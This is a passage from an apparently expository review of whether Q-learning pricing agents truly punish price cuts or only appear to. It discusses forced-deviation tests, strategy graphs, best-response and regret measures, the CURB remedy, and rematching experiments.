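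The rival's response is harder to explain. Lambin, for example, attributes it to how the agents experimented during training. The same agents also cut their prices after a rival raises its price, which would be odd if their pricing rule were meant to deter undercutting.

The profit calculation also tests only one plan, which is to undercut for the forced period and then return to the earlier policy, including whatever low prices that policy sets during the price war. An agent that planned its next prices around the rival's response might still profit from undercutting.

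## Can the same response arise without a rule of punishment?

If a forced price cut sets off a price war and costs the agent that made it, this doesn't prove that the agents have learned to punish each other. Den Boer and colleagues showed this by constructing two policies for the two-price game that produce exactly this response, although one of the agents could undercut the other forever at no cost.

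### One path, several policies

In the notation that writes win-stay-lose-shift as CDDC, with C for the high price and D for the low one, agent A uses CCDC and agent B uses CDCC. Together, the two policies work like this:

| In the last round | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both priced high | high | high |
| Only A priced low | low | low |
| Only B priced low | high | high |
| Both priced low | high | high |

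Suppose both agents are pricing high and a researcher forces A to price low for one round. Both agents then price low for a round and return to the high price. Two win-stay-lose-shift agents would charge the same prices as these two after such a cut, so the profits would be the same too. In both cases, A gains 0.0304 at first, but the cut loses money overall if δ exceeds 0.2653. The table for two win-stay-lose-shift agents differs from this one only in the third row, where both win-stay-lose-shift agents would price low.

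That row applies when the researcher forces B to price low instead. Both agents price high in the next round, and B keeps its gain of 0.0304. B could undercut in every round, because A prices low only after a round in which A alone did so. B would then earn 0.3679 a round instead of 0.3375, while A would earn 0.1180. Pricing high is therefore a mistake for B at any discount factor.

The test result is correct for A, which keeps its price high because of the threat of punishment. B does punish A, and A's policy is an exact best response to B's if δ exceeds 0.2653. But the result does not apply to B, which keeps its price high because it has failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

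Forcing A to cut its price never leads to a round in which only B prices low, so it doesn't test the third row. Four pairs of policies have the same other three rows, but only one is a pair of win-stay-lose-shift agents. In the two-price game, forcing each agent in turn to cut its price tests the missing row. With 15 prices, a pair typically passes through about six of its 225 situations as it recovers from a cut, so even two tests leave most of each agent's policy unobserved. Den Boer and colleagues recommend also testing price increases and permanent changes.

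They also complained that the original results were averages, which could hide pairs with quite different responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have largely answered this complaint in their replication by counting pairs one at a time.

### Price wars after a price increase

The standard market allows another test because agents can charge more than the collusive price, which they cannot do in the two-price game. Deterring undercutting does not require punishing a rival for charging more. Yet Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price increases also set off aggressive price wars.

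Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in their 1,024 pairs. When they forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of them, from 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then returned to their earlier level. The forced increase had already lowered the first agent's profit for the period from 0.32 to about 0.26 and raised the rival's to about 0.40, but the rival still responded with a price war.

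Part of this response may be ordinary profit-seeking. Against a seller charging the monopoly price, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.66, so a rival that cared only about current profit would also cut its price from 1.78. That accounts for a little under half of the drop, but current profit cannot explain why the rival goes below 1.66. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) similarly finds that, in tests where the rival could see a price cut, between a third and a half of its apparent punishment was an ordinary best response. The paper therefore subtracts the single-period best response before measuring punishment.

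Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that punishing higher prices is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger does it too. *Learning to Charge More* describes grim trigger as a return to the competitive price after any departure from the collusive price, up or down. A price war after an increase is therefore compatible with collusion, but this does not explain why the agents would learn to start one, which Calvano and colleagues themselves call puzzling. A person can write a single instruction, "if anything changes, price low", that also covers increases, whereas a Q-learning agent has separate estimates for each of the 225 situations and has to learn each response by trial and error.

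One possible explanation is that each agent does best by pricing low after an increase if its rival is going to do the same. Neither then has a reason to change, although the price war serves no purpose. That would fit Lambin's view, in *Less than meets the eye*, that such responses do not cause the high prices.

Epivent and Lambin also found that agents sometimes settled on outcomes worse for them than the Nash outcome, and still penalized deviations. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the available prices were shifted below the Nash price, and the agents punished moves back up toward it. Such behavior can be an equilibrium, because sellers will accept a bad outcome if leaving it is even worse for a while. But human cartels are not known to behave this way, and customers benefit from the low prices. The agents seem to develop these responses around whatever outcome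 they reach, which makes it less likely that the responses explain why prices are high.

However, not all agents that learn to charge high prices respond to a deviation by punishing it. In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues forced deviations on two kinds of agents with high prices. Patient agents that had explored at random punished the deviation, but agents with optimistic initialization and a discount factor near zero did not. A theory that treats the response as only a side effect of learning has to explain this difference.

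### Why frozen policies return to their old prices

Prices usually recover after a forced deviation, and Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that their agents had learned to resume cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices would often recover anyway under frozen policies.

A pair of agents in the standard market can be in only 225 situations. With learning and exploration switched off, each situation always leads to the same next one, which may be itself. Within 225 periods the agents must therefore return to an earlier situation, and from then on they repeat the same prices. The price pair or cycle they repeat is an attractor, and the situations that lead to it form its basin. If a forced deviation leaves the agents in the same basin, they will return to their old prices, whatever the reason for the deviation.

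Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every trained pair from all 225 situations. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every situation led to the same attractor. They then compared the trained pairs with 1,024 pairs whose Q-tables they had filled with random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of situations in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
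| Forced deviations followed by a return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random policies contain no rule, yet they return to their old prices in 70 percent of trials. A return alone is therefore poor evidence of punishment. With training, agents return faster and more reliably, and the prices they return to are more likely to be high.

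But training also produced the single basin. If each situation led to another chosen at random, only about 8 percent of pairs would have a single attractor, compared with 89 percent of the trained pairs. The single basin explains why prices return after any deviation, but it is still unclear why training creates it. One possible reason is that the agents learn to forgive after punishing.

The two-price game shows how little a single basin reveals about punishment:

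| Pair of policies | Where the agents end up | Does the pair deter undercutting? |
|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay-lose-shift agents | Both high, from all four situations | Yes, if δ is above about 0.27 |
| CCDC and CDCC | Both high, from all four situations | Only by the CCDC agent |
| Two win-shift-lose-shift agents | Alternating high and low, from all four situations | No |
| Two grim-trigger agents | Both high if both were high, otherwise both low | Yes, if δ is above about 0.21 |
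| Two agents that always price low | Both low, from all four situations | There is no high price to protect |

Of the 256 possible pairs, 142 have a single attractor. These include the win-stay-lose-shift pair, which punishes undercutting, and many pairs that don't. Grim trigger, the standard textbook punishment, has two attractors because it never forgives. A single attractor therefore neither shows that agents punish nor rules it out. Trained agents do sometimes learn to punish and then forgive. In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which compares pricing algorithms with people, the most successful Q-learning agents learned win-stay-lose-shift.

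Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and argue that, with a single attractor, the prices after an undercut and after an increase cannot differ. But prices can take different routes to the same attractor. When CCDC plays CDCC, for example, there is a single attractor, yet a cut by one agent leads to a round of low prices while a cut by the other does not. A single attractor therefore doesn't explain why agents start a price war after an increase.

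### Could the agents have learned a clear rule?

A table of 225 situations is large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand, using tables of the same size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The second does the same, but also charges the Nash price whenever its own last price was the Nash price. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then returned to a high price, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped punishing.

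The table can therefore hold a punishment rule, but neither of these rules would pass the usual forced-deviation test if both sellers used it. Suppose two agents use the forgiving rule and a researcher forces one to undercut. In the next period, its rival punishes while the deviator returns to the high price. The deviator then punishes that low price just as the rival returns to the high price, and they take turns punishing each other forever. Two agents with the unforgiving rule would stay at the Nash price. Trained pairs usually recover within a few periods, so what they have learned works differently from either rule.

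The trained agents' tables look much less orderly than the handwritten ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe them as "salt-and-pepper", with high and low prices scattered across similar situations. They attribute this to fading exploration. Late in training, the agents visit only a few situations near their usual prices, so the other entries keep their starting values or reflect a handful of trials.

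They also compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the best single-period response. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. This comparison provides little evidence about punishment, because a punishing agent need not follow the single-period best response. Grim trigger, for example, sets the same low price after every cut, however large.

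The disorder in the tables is better evidence. An agent with a general rule against undercutting should respond similarly to similar cuts. In the original experiment, the rival's average response was almost the same for small and large cuts, but averages over many pairs can look regular even if the individual policies do not. An irregular policy can still make particular cuts unprofitable without amounting to a general rule.

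### Agents that punish themselves

For the simple simulated market, Harrington suggested prohibiting programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices, since they can reward or punish the rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) tested whether this would be enough by training pairs of Q-learning agents that could see only their own last price, in a version of the standard market with five prices and stronger competition. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

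Courthoud then forced one agent to undercut its rival, which could not see the cut and kept its price high. The undercutting agent lowered its price even further over the next few periods, then returned to its old price. Its profit rose in the period of the forced cut and fell below its usual level afterward. A researcher who looked only at this agent's profit would see the pattern expected from punishment, but the agent's own further price cuts caused the loss.

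Courthoud explains that this behavior lasts because an agent rarely explores twice in a row late in training. If it acts at random in 1 percent of periods, it does so twice in a row only about once in 10,000 periods. After trying an undercut, the agent therefore almost always returns to its learned policy, which sets an even lower price and earns little, so the undercut seems unprofitable. To learn that it can keep undercutting at a profit, the agent would have to explore again in the next period. Because it rarely does, its estimates remain wrong about both the undercut and what to do afterward.

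Courthoud notes that this behavior fits the wording of Harrington's definition, because a firm that departs from the high price is punished. But the rival does nothing, so neither seller threatens the other. When Courthoud kept one agent's policy fixed and retrained the other from scratch, the retrained agent found a more profitable policy. It found no such improvement against a rival that always charged the Nash price.

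One can tell self-punishment from retaliation by calculating what the deviator would have earned if its rival had not reacted. In the original experiment, the deviator earned 0.248 in the period after its price cut. If the rival had kept its price at 1.78, the deviator would have earned 0.353, which is more than it earned before the cut. The rival's reaction therefore caused the loss, unlike in Courthoud's market.

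*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* also reports high prices among agents that could not see each other's price cuts. Keeping the same two agents together during training raised prices as much when the rival's prices were hidden as it did overall. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is less reliable than a planned test. Still, it suggests that something other than retaliation may explain part of the high prices among agents that can retaliate.

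### Reading collusion from a strategy graph

A forced deviation follows one route through a pair's policies. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose examining all the routes at once. They draw every situation as a point, with an arrow to the situation that follows it. The resulting strategy graph shows how the agents would return from any deviation, and it requires no information about demand or the competitive price.

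The two most important measurements are maximum betweenness and attractor in-degree. Maximum betweenness is the largest number of routes to the attractor that pass through any single point outside it. Attractor in-degree is the number of points that lead directly into the attractor, including the attractor itself, averaged over the attractor's points if it is a cycle. If agents punish every deviation before they forgive it, many routes should pass through a punishment, and few should lead straight back to the high price.

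In the two-price game, these measurements separate policies that a forced cut by one agent can confuse:

| Pair of policies | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree |
|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay-lose-shift agents | 3 | 2 |
| CCDC and CDCC | 2 | 3 |
| Two agents that always price low | 1 | 4 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed the measurements in a game with three prices and nine situations, which has 101 equilibria across discount factors. Maximum betweenness was 1 in all 28 equilibria they class as competitive, and between 5 and 8 in the 25 that lead to the monopoly price. Average attractor in-degree was 6.75 in the competitive group and 2.48 in the monopoly group.

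They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, at discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit-based collusion index correlated with maximum betweenness at 0.67 and with attractor in-degree at −0.67. Among pairs with δ = 0.95 and an index above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224. In these pairs, almost every route back to the usual prices passed through the same situation.

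A single large basin of attraction is weak evidence for or against punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expected collusion to go with such a basin, because agents that punish and forgive must be able to return to the high price from almost any state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the same feature as evidence against punishment. In the three-price game, all 25 monopoly-price equilibria had a single basin, but so did at least one competitive equilibrium. Among the 1,800 trained pairs, the number of attractors correlated only weakly with the collusion index (−0.13).

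The other measurements don't identify punishment directly either, because the graph does not show which prices belong to which points. For example, reversing every action in win-stay-lose-shift gives the policy DCCD. Two agents with this policy normally price low. If only one prices high, both price high for a round and then return to the low price. Their graph has the same shape as that of two win-stay-lose-shift agents, but they end up at the competitive price. A point that lies on every route also need not be a punishment. It may only be the last step before the usual prices, and prices there could be high or low.

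The correlations are also limited evidence of punishment, because the collusion index measures profit. They show that a certain kind of graph tends to accompany high profits, but pairs that reach high prices through a failure to learn could have such graphs too.

The method can also miss punishment. It examines only the largest connected part of the graph, where two grim-trigger agents that can no longer return to the high price mostly charge the competitive price. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive also contain a high price protected by the threat of permanent low prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that trained agents rarely end up with such policies.

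They present the method as a way for an authority to decide which pricing programs to examine more closely, and state that it "is not a finding of collusion". The authority would need access to the frozen policies but not to the code or training data. The number of situations could still become a problem, since extending the memory from one period to two in the standard market would raise that number from 225 to 50,625.

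## Would a better-planned deviation pay?

A price cut that loses money in the forced-deviation test might still pay if the deviator also planned its prices during the price war that follows. In the earlier example, two agents in the standard market each charge 1.78 and earn 0.322. One cuts its price to 1.62 and earns 0.354 for one period, but it loses more than it gained once the rival responds with 1.54. Suppose the rival's table also contains an odd entry left over from training, so that if the deviator charges 1.51 while the rival charges 1.54, the rival's next price is 1.97. The deviator can then charge 1.51 during the price war, earning 0.252, and undercut the 1.97 with 1.66, earning 0.427. If the rival responds with 1.54 again, the deviator can repeat these two steps forever. With δ = 0.95, the whole plan, including the first cut, is worth 6.76 in discounted profit, compared with 6.44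 for staying at 1.78.

Game theorists check plans of any length with the one-shot deviation principle. If an agent cannot gain in any situation by changing one action and then returning to its policy, it cannot gain from a longer deviation either. The check must cover every situation. In the example, a single price cut from 1.78 loses money, but the longer plan is profitable, so some single change during the price war must be profitable too.

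### Equilibrium on and off the path

Two learned policies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither agent could earn more by switching to another plan, starting from the prices the pair normally charges. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the same is also true from every other situation, including those the agents would reach only after a deviation. Subgame perfection makes the threat of punishment credible.

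In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, a win-stay-lose-shift agent and a grim-trigger agent that both price high are in a Nash equilibrium, because each would lose by undercutting the other. But if both ever price low, the win-stay-lose-shift agent returns to the high price while the grim-trigger agent keeps pricing low. The win-stay-lose-shift agent then alternates between earning 0.1180 and 0.2229, and would do better to keep pricing low too, so the pair is not subgame perfect. Den Boer and colleagues' three equilibrium pairs, in contrast, are optimal in all four situations.

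### Solving for the best response

With 15 prices, nobody can check every pair of policies, but one can check any given pair exactly. Once researchers freeze one agent's policy, that agent becomes a fixed table of responses, and the other faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 situations. The value of each situation s is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ · V(p, r(s))]

Here r(s) is the price the frozen rival charges in situation s, p is the agent's price, and π is the agent's profit. The two prices make up the next situation, so the formula accounts for the rival's reactions.

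Dynamic programming solves these equations by starting from any guess for the 225 values and repeatedly recalculating each one from the others. At δ = 0.95, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 5 percent, so 300 passes reduce it to less than a millionth of its original size. The prices that achieve the maximum are the best response. A plan with a longer memory cannot do better, because the rival's price depends only on the last period's prices.

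### Two measures of the same agents

Calvano and colleagues measured how much an agent forfeits by not playing a best response. They call this the Q-loss and express it as a percentage of the agent's payoff. In their main experiment, 50.5 percent of pairs were in a Nash equilibrium on the path they played, and the mean Q-loss on that path was 0.2 percent. Equilibrium was more common among pairs with constant prices (67 percent) than among pairs with two-period cycles (29 percent) or longer ones (2.5 percent). The equilibrium pairs had an average profit-based collusion index of 0.854, against 0.849 for all pairs, so high profits did not depend on agents' mistakes as this method measures them. Subgame-perfect equilibria were very rare, and the mean Q-loss across all 225 situations was 1.8 percent. The researchers concluded that trained agents offer very little scope for exploitation, "no matter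 how smart the opponent is".

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the full problem for each of their 2,048 agents and reached a very different result. Switching to the best response would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Different training explains part of the gap. In the five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the mean gain was 10.4 percent, though five pairs give only a rough estimate.

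Most of the gap seems to arise because the two groups measured different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the Q-loss as the gain from changing one action on the path and then returning to the old policy. The 2020 paper's description supports this reading because it mentions solving a system of linear equations. The value of following a fixed policy satisfies linear equations, whereas the formula for a best response contains a maximum and is not linear. If they are right, the 50.5 percent are pairs in which no single change on the path pays. This includes every Nash equilibrium, but also pairs that a longer plan could exploit.

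Small losses in single steps can add up to a large total. A plan's gain equals the discounted sum of the gains from its steps, each calculated as if the agent returned to its old policy immediately afterward. At δ = 0.95 the discount weights add up to 20, so steps that gain 0.9 percent on average produce a total gain of about 17.5 percent. An average gain of that size per step is plausible, given the mean loss of 1.8 percent across all situations in the 2020 experiment. The figures come from different sets of agents, so the comparison is rough, but they need not conflict.

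It is harder to defend the claim that even a smart opponent could not exploit the agents, because a smart opponent would not limit itself to one-step changes. However, it would need to know its rival's table, and the rival would have to stay frozen throughout. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* includes a deviation of intermediate difficulty that lasts five periods, but the deviator repeats the price that was most profitable in the first period, so it still does not adapt to the rival's response.

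A large best-response gain can come from errors in the rival's table as well as from weak punishment. If a rival kept charging 1.78 whatever happened, a seller could earn at most 0.354 per period against it, or 10 percent more than 0.322. To gain 17.5 percent from that starting point, the seller must sometimes get its rival to charge more than 1.78, as in the example with the strange entry. This reasoning doesn't apply to every agent, because pairs with lower or unequal prices have more room for improvement. But it suggests that many of the most profitable plans exploit such errors, in addition to any failure to punish.

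### Beliefs that no experience corrects

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest but do not prove that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. This means each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about what happens on the path of play but untested off it.

Self-confirming equilibrium fits Q-learning agents, because agents that update only the Q-value of the action they take correct their estimates only for prices they still charge. But the concept doesn't separate genuine from spurious collusion, since every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. For example, two grim-trigger agents with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 correctly believe that an undercut would end the high prices, but they never test that belief.

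Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because agents never try to deviate, not because deviating would be unprofitable. This understates the role of retaliation. Late in training, agents rarely experiment twice in a row, so nearly all their experiments are one-period deviations, which lost money in 92 percent of the pairs. Retaliation therefore discourages the experiments an agent is likely to make, and without those experiments it is unlikely to discover a longer, profitable plan. Punishment and poor exploration could together keep prices high. Their paper allows for something like this when it calls the deterrence "incomplete", meaning genuine for the one-period cut but spurious for the best plan.

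### How close to optimal is close enough?

A firm can follow a strategy without following the best one, so requiring an exact best response is too strict. Almost none of these agents would meet that standard. Economists often relax it by using an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than some small amount by changing its strategy. But no particular percentage gain separates a strategy from a learning failure.

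How easily an agent could find the better plan should matter as well. Missing a 9 percent gain from always pricing low against a passive rival is a worse mistake than missing a 17 percent gain that requires a precise sequence of prices to trigger a strange entry in the rival's table. Retraining one agent against a frozen partner, as Courthoud does, helps because it shows what an ordinary learner can find, whereas an average gain from dynamic programming combines improvements that are easy to find with ones that are hard.

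Theory also gives a reason to expect some learning programs to leave no such gains. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies actor-critic Q-learning, in which an agent stores its policy separately from its value estimates and gradually moves the policy toward the action with the highest estimate. If these agents' policies settle, they must settle at a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response in every situation. The equilibrium can be collusive. In one example, firms restrict output in one situation and punish each other with high output in another.

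The proof assumes that the value estimates eventually become accurate, apart from a limited and well-behaved error. Agents in the standard market stop exploring, so their estimates for situations they no longer visit may stay inaccurate. Possnig's result therefore doesn't contradict the 17.5 percent figure. It suggests that the gains come from how these agents learn, since collusion can occur without such gains.

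### Dismantling the punishments

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* starts from the opposite view. It treats the trained policies as an implicit simple penal code, which consists of a normal path and punishment paths, and it uses this concept to define collusion. An agent that deviates from a punishment path is also punished. At every point on every path, the gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the resulting punishment, so a simple penal code is subgame perfect by definition.

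The paper's model assumes that learned policies form such a code, based on the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. That experiment hardly ever produced a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the assumption can only be approximately true. But an approximate code may still contain punishments that matter, and one can test this by removing them.

The proposed method, CURB, makes two changes to training. The first reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how differently the agent prices after its rival defects and after its rival cooperates. The difference is 0 if the agent's prices have the same distribution in both cases and 1 if they never overlap. For example, an agent that always charges 1.78 after cooperation and 1.54 after defection has a difference of 1. With a penalty strength of 0.2, it loses a fifth of the monopoly profit every period. In the experiments, a defection is any price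 below the rival's median price over the last 500 periods.

The other change is to feed each agent made-up experiences in which it undercuts and nobody retaliates. Each agent receives five of these every 100 periods.

With both changes, prices became competitive. Over 20 runs in the standard market, the profit-based collusion index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 at a penalty strength of 0.2, and to 0.002 at 0.5. Average prices fell from about 1.82 to about 1.47. With three sellers, the weaker penalty only partly reduced collusion, but the stronger one brought the index close to zero.

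The penalty alone, at a strength of 0.2, only partly reduced collusion, and the made-up experiences alone had little effect. According to the paper, removing punishment may not restore competition because two agents that always charge the monopoly price do not react to each other and so incur no penalty. Their high prices would then be spurious collusion.

The made-up experiences had only a weak effect, even though each agent received 150,000 of them over three million periods. They should help correct estimates that undervalue the immediate profit from undercutting, so if such estimates were the only reason for high prices, prices should have fallen. The agents may still have expected low profits after an undercut because their real rivals kept retaliating. The weak effect supports a role for punishment, though it doesn't show that the agents' expectations were right.

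A forced-deviation test confirmed that the penalty can remove retaliation. After agents trained with only the penalty, at a strength of 0.5, the rival no longer reacted to a forced price cut. But the penalty also applies when a seller reacts to its rival by lowering its price because a lower price has become more profitable. The drop in prices therefore shows that these two changes together can prevent collusion, but not how much of the original price depended on threats.

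The accompanying theorem doesn't answer this question either. It proves that learning can't settle on a penal code with real punishments if the penalty is strong enough. The penalty must be at least the difference between the highest and lowest profits an agent can earn in one period. In the standard market that difference is about 1 on the paper's scale, where the monopoly profit equals 1, so the penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 are too weak for the guarantee. The fall in prices is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't cover.

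### Looking for missed profits in market data

All these calculations require access to the agents' policies or training. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that an authority could apply to data from a seller's pricing program. For each price the seller charged, the authority finds the single replacement price that would have earned the most in the periods when the seller charged that price, with rivals' prices held fixed. The seller's calibrated regret is the missed profit averaged over all periods, and the seller passes if this regret is low enough.

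Looking at each price separately matters when a seller knows something about demand. In one of their examples, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows won't pay much and 0.66 to the others. Charging everyone the same price would not earn more, but lowering 0.66 to 0.60 would. A comparison with the best single price would therefore not show that 0.66 is too high.

Regret differs from a best-response gain because it leaves out the rival's reaction. The two-price game with δ = 0.95 shows what each measure detects:

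| Pair of policies | Gain from the best response | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay-lose-shift agents, both pricing high | 0 | 0.0304 |
| Two agents that always price high | 9% | 0.0304 |
| Two agents that always price low | 0 | 0 |

The regret test treats the first two pairs alike, although only the first punishes undercutting. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard high prices that rest on punishment as collusive and think it reasonable to require sellers to use programs that optimize well. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge that a program can fail the test merely because it optimizes badly, but they see no reasonable business purpose for using such a program. They also stress that the result depends on what a program did in a particular run. A seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive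 and a competitive program passes if it ends up using the competitive one.

To calculate regret, the authority must estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The 2024 method requires the seller to choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If the seller charges a price 5 percent of the time, the authority multiplies the sales at that price by 20 to account for the periods when the seller charged something else. The 2025 version also works for sellers that never charge some prices. The authority assumes the seller would have sold as much at such a price as at the next lower price it might have charged, which gives the highest regret consistent with the data.

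These estimates can require enormous amounts of data. Suppose a seller chooses among 15 prices, none above 1, and charges each at least 1 percent of the time. For a regret target of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in both papers guarantees a reliable result only after about 400 billion periods. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

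A seller charging high prices can also pass the test if the authority is uncertain about its costs. In their simulation, two memoryless Q-learning agents with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the authority knew its cost and pass if the authority considered 0.3 plausible. Failing would correctly indicate that prices were too high, but it would not be evidence of a threat, because neither agent could retaliate.

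Combining regret with a best-response calculation tells us more, but even that cannot identify a threat. If a seller has positive regret but no better plan, its rival's reactions must make a price cut unprofitable, though those reactions need not be punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller whose fixed distribution of prices is in equilibrium with a learning rival. The rival has almost no regret. The seller must have some, because prices would be competitive if neither did. If the seller changed its prices, the rival would adjust, and the change would not increase the seller's profit.

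## Does the behavior survive a change of partner?

Most tests of trained agents keep each agent with its training partner. These tests can show that an agent responds to a price cut, but not whether it would respond the same way to any rival. Researchers test this by rematching, which pairs agents from separate training runs. An agent that has learned a general rule for rewarding restraint and punishing defection should apply it to a new rival. If high prices instead depend on a convention that two agents developed together, the high prices should disappear when researchers separate the pair.

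Researchers can rematch agents with their policies frozen, so that their prices reflect only what they learned before the rematch. If the agents instead keep updating their Q-values, their prices soon also reflect what they learn from the new rival.

Neither version tests directly for genuine collusion, as the two-price game shows. Suppose δ = 0.95 and each agent trained with a partner that followed the same rule as its own:

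| Rematched agents | When do both end up pricing high? | Did each rule deter undercutting by the old partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay-lose-shift agents | From all four situations | Yes |
| A win-stay-lose-shift agent and a grim-trigger agent | Only if both start high | Yes |
| Two agents that always price high | From all four situations | No |

Two agents that learned to punish while training with other partners usually fail to keep prices high when paired with each other. Agents that always price high easily keep prices high with a new partner, even without having learned to punish.

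### Rematching with learning on

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained agents with new partners to see whether firms could train pricing programs before using them in a market. In a board game such as Go, a program can use almost everything it learned in training against a new opponent. But pricing programs have to coordinate, and different pairs may learn to do so in different ways.

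The researchers switched exploration off but left learning on. At first the profit-based collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". The index then rose again, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original training time. Reactivating exploration restored the original level. The recovery was fast compared with training but would be slow in a market. If sellers changed prices every 15 minutes, the 40,000 periods in the plot of the recovery would last about 14 months.

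The rematched agents may have recovered because their old value estimates were too high, so the recovery doesn't show that they had kept a collusive strategy. An agent that earned 0.322 per period with its old partner values that outcome at 6.44. With the index at 0.20, it earns about 0.246 per period, which is worth only 4.92. Because its estimates are now too high, it tries one price after another, much as it would under optimistic initialization. Calvano and colleagues found that agents with high starting Q-values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly. In 2023 they classified high prices that arise from optimistic initialization as spurious.

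### Rematching with learning off

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* tested trained agents outside their training environment. High prices consistently broke down, and the agents tended toward Nash prices. With further learning, the agents returned to high prices, but only in the environment they were then learning in, even after they had learned in several environments in turn.

A later version of the study, written with Filip Mellgren, used a grid of 20 prices. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report, frozen agents returned to Nash prices on average even when their training runs differed only in their random numbers. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn attribute this to overfitting, in which each agent had adapted so closely to its training partner that its policy failed with any other agent.

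Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a larger test, with 2,000 random matchings of their frozen agents. The price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the matchings ended with prices below the Nash price. An index of 0.134 corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. If both sellers charged that price, they would score about 0.22 on the profit scale, close to the low point Calvano and colleagues found.

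Profits can be lower still if the two sellers charge different prices. If one charges 1.43 and the other 1.97, the average price is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, but the sellers earn about 0.35 and 0.09. Their average profit of 0.222 is slightly below the Nash profit. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that rematched agents can earn less than they would at competitive prices. In a test described in an appendix, they randomly matched agents from 12 trained pairs, and most of the matchings earned less than the competitive profit over the first 100 periods.

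### Why a real threat might not transfer

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion in this market is a convention between the two agents, not a strategy of either one. But an agent can have a real retaliatory strategy that works with only one partner, just as human cartels are specific to their members.

Suppose two pairs of agents have each settled at 1.78, and both pairs punish an undercut before returning to that price. The agents in one pair punish at 1.54 and return to 1.78 after a period in which both charged 1.54. The agents in the other pair do the same at 1.51. Each pair's punishment may make undercutting unprofitable. If researchers match one agent from each pair, an undercut can lead to a period in which one charges 1.54 and the other 1.51. Neither agent has much experience with that situation, so each one's next price depends on starting values or a few early trials.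 The new pair may never return to 1.78.

This account fits well with a result from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who rematched agents whose pairs had converged to the same price and found that the index was still only 0.138. If both sellers in each pair had charged one constant price, rematched agents that started at that price would stay there, because each agent's policy is to repeat it. The researchers averaged over all 225 starting situations, so the low index means that few of the other situations led back to the high price. But agents that had failed to learn about undercutting could also fail to return to that price, so the low index doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

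Behavior that survives a change of partner does not prove that there is a threat of retaliation either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn made collusion robust by letting each agent see only its own last price. Once frozen, such an agent follows the same sequence of prices from a given starting price, whatever its rival does. A new partner therefore cannot change its prices, but the agent also cannot retaliate. Courthoud's agents had the same restriction, and they punished only themselves.

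The original pair still provides the best evidence about a threat against the original partner. The one-period cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs because of how the partner responded, and rematching the agents doesn't change that. Rematching matters more for remedies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that new entrants, rotation of sellers or retraining would destroy coordination among frozen policies, although agents that keep learning could rebuild it.

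### Opponents with known strategies

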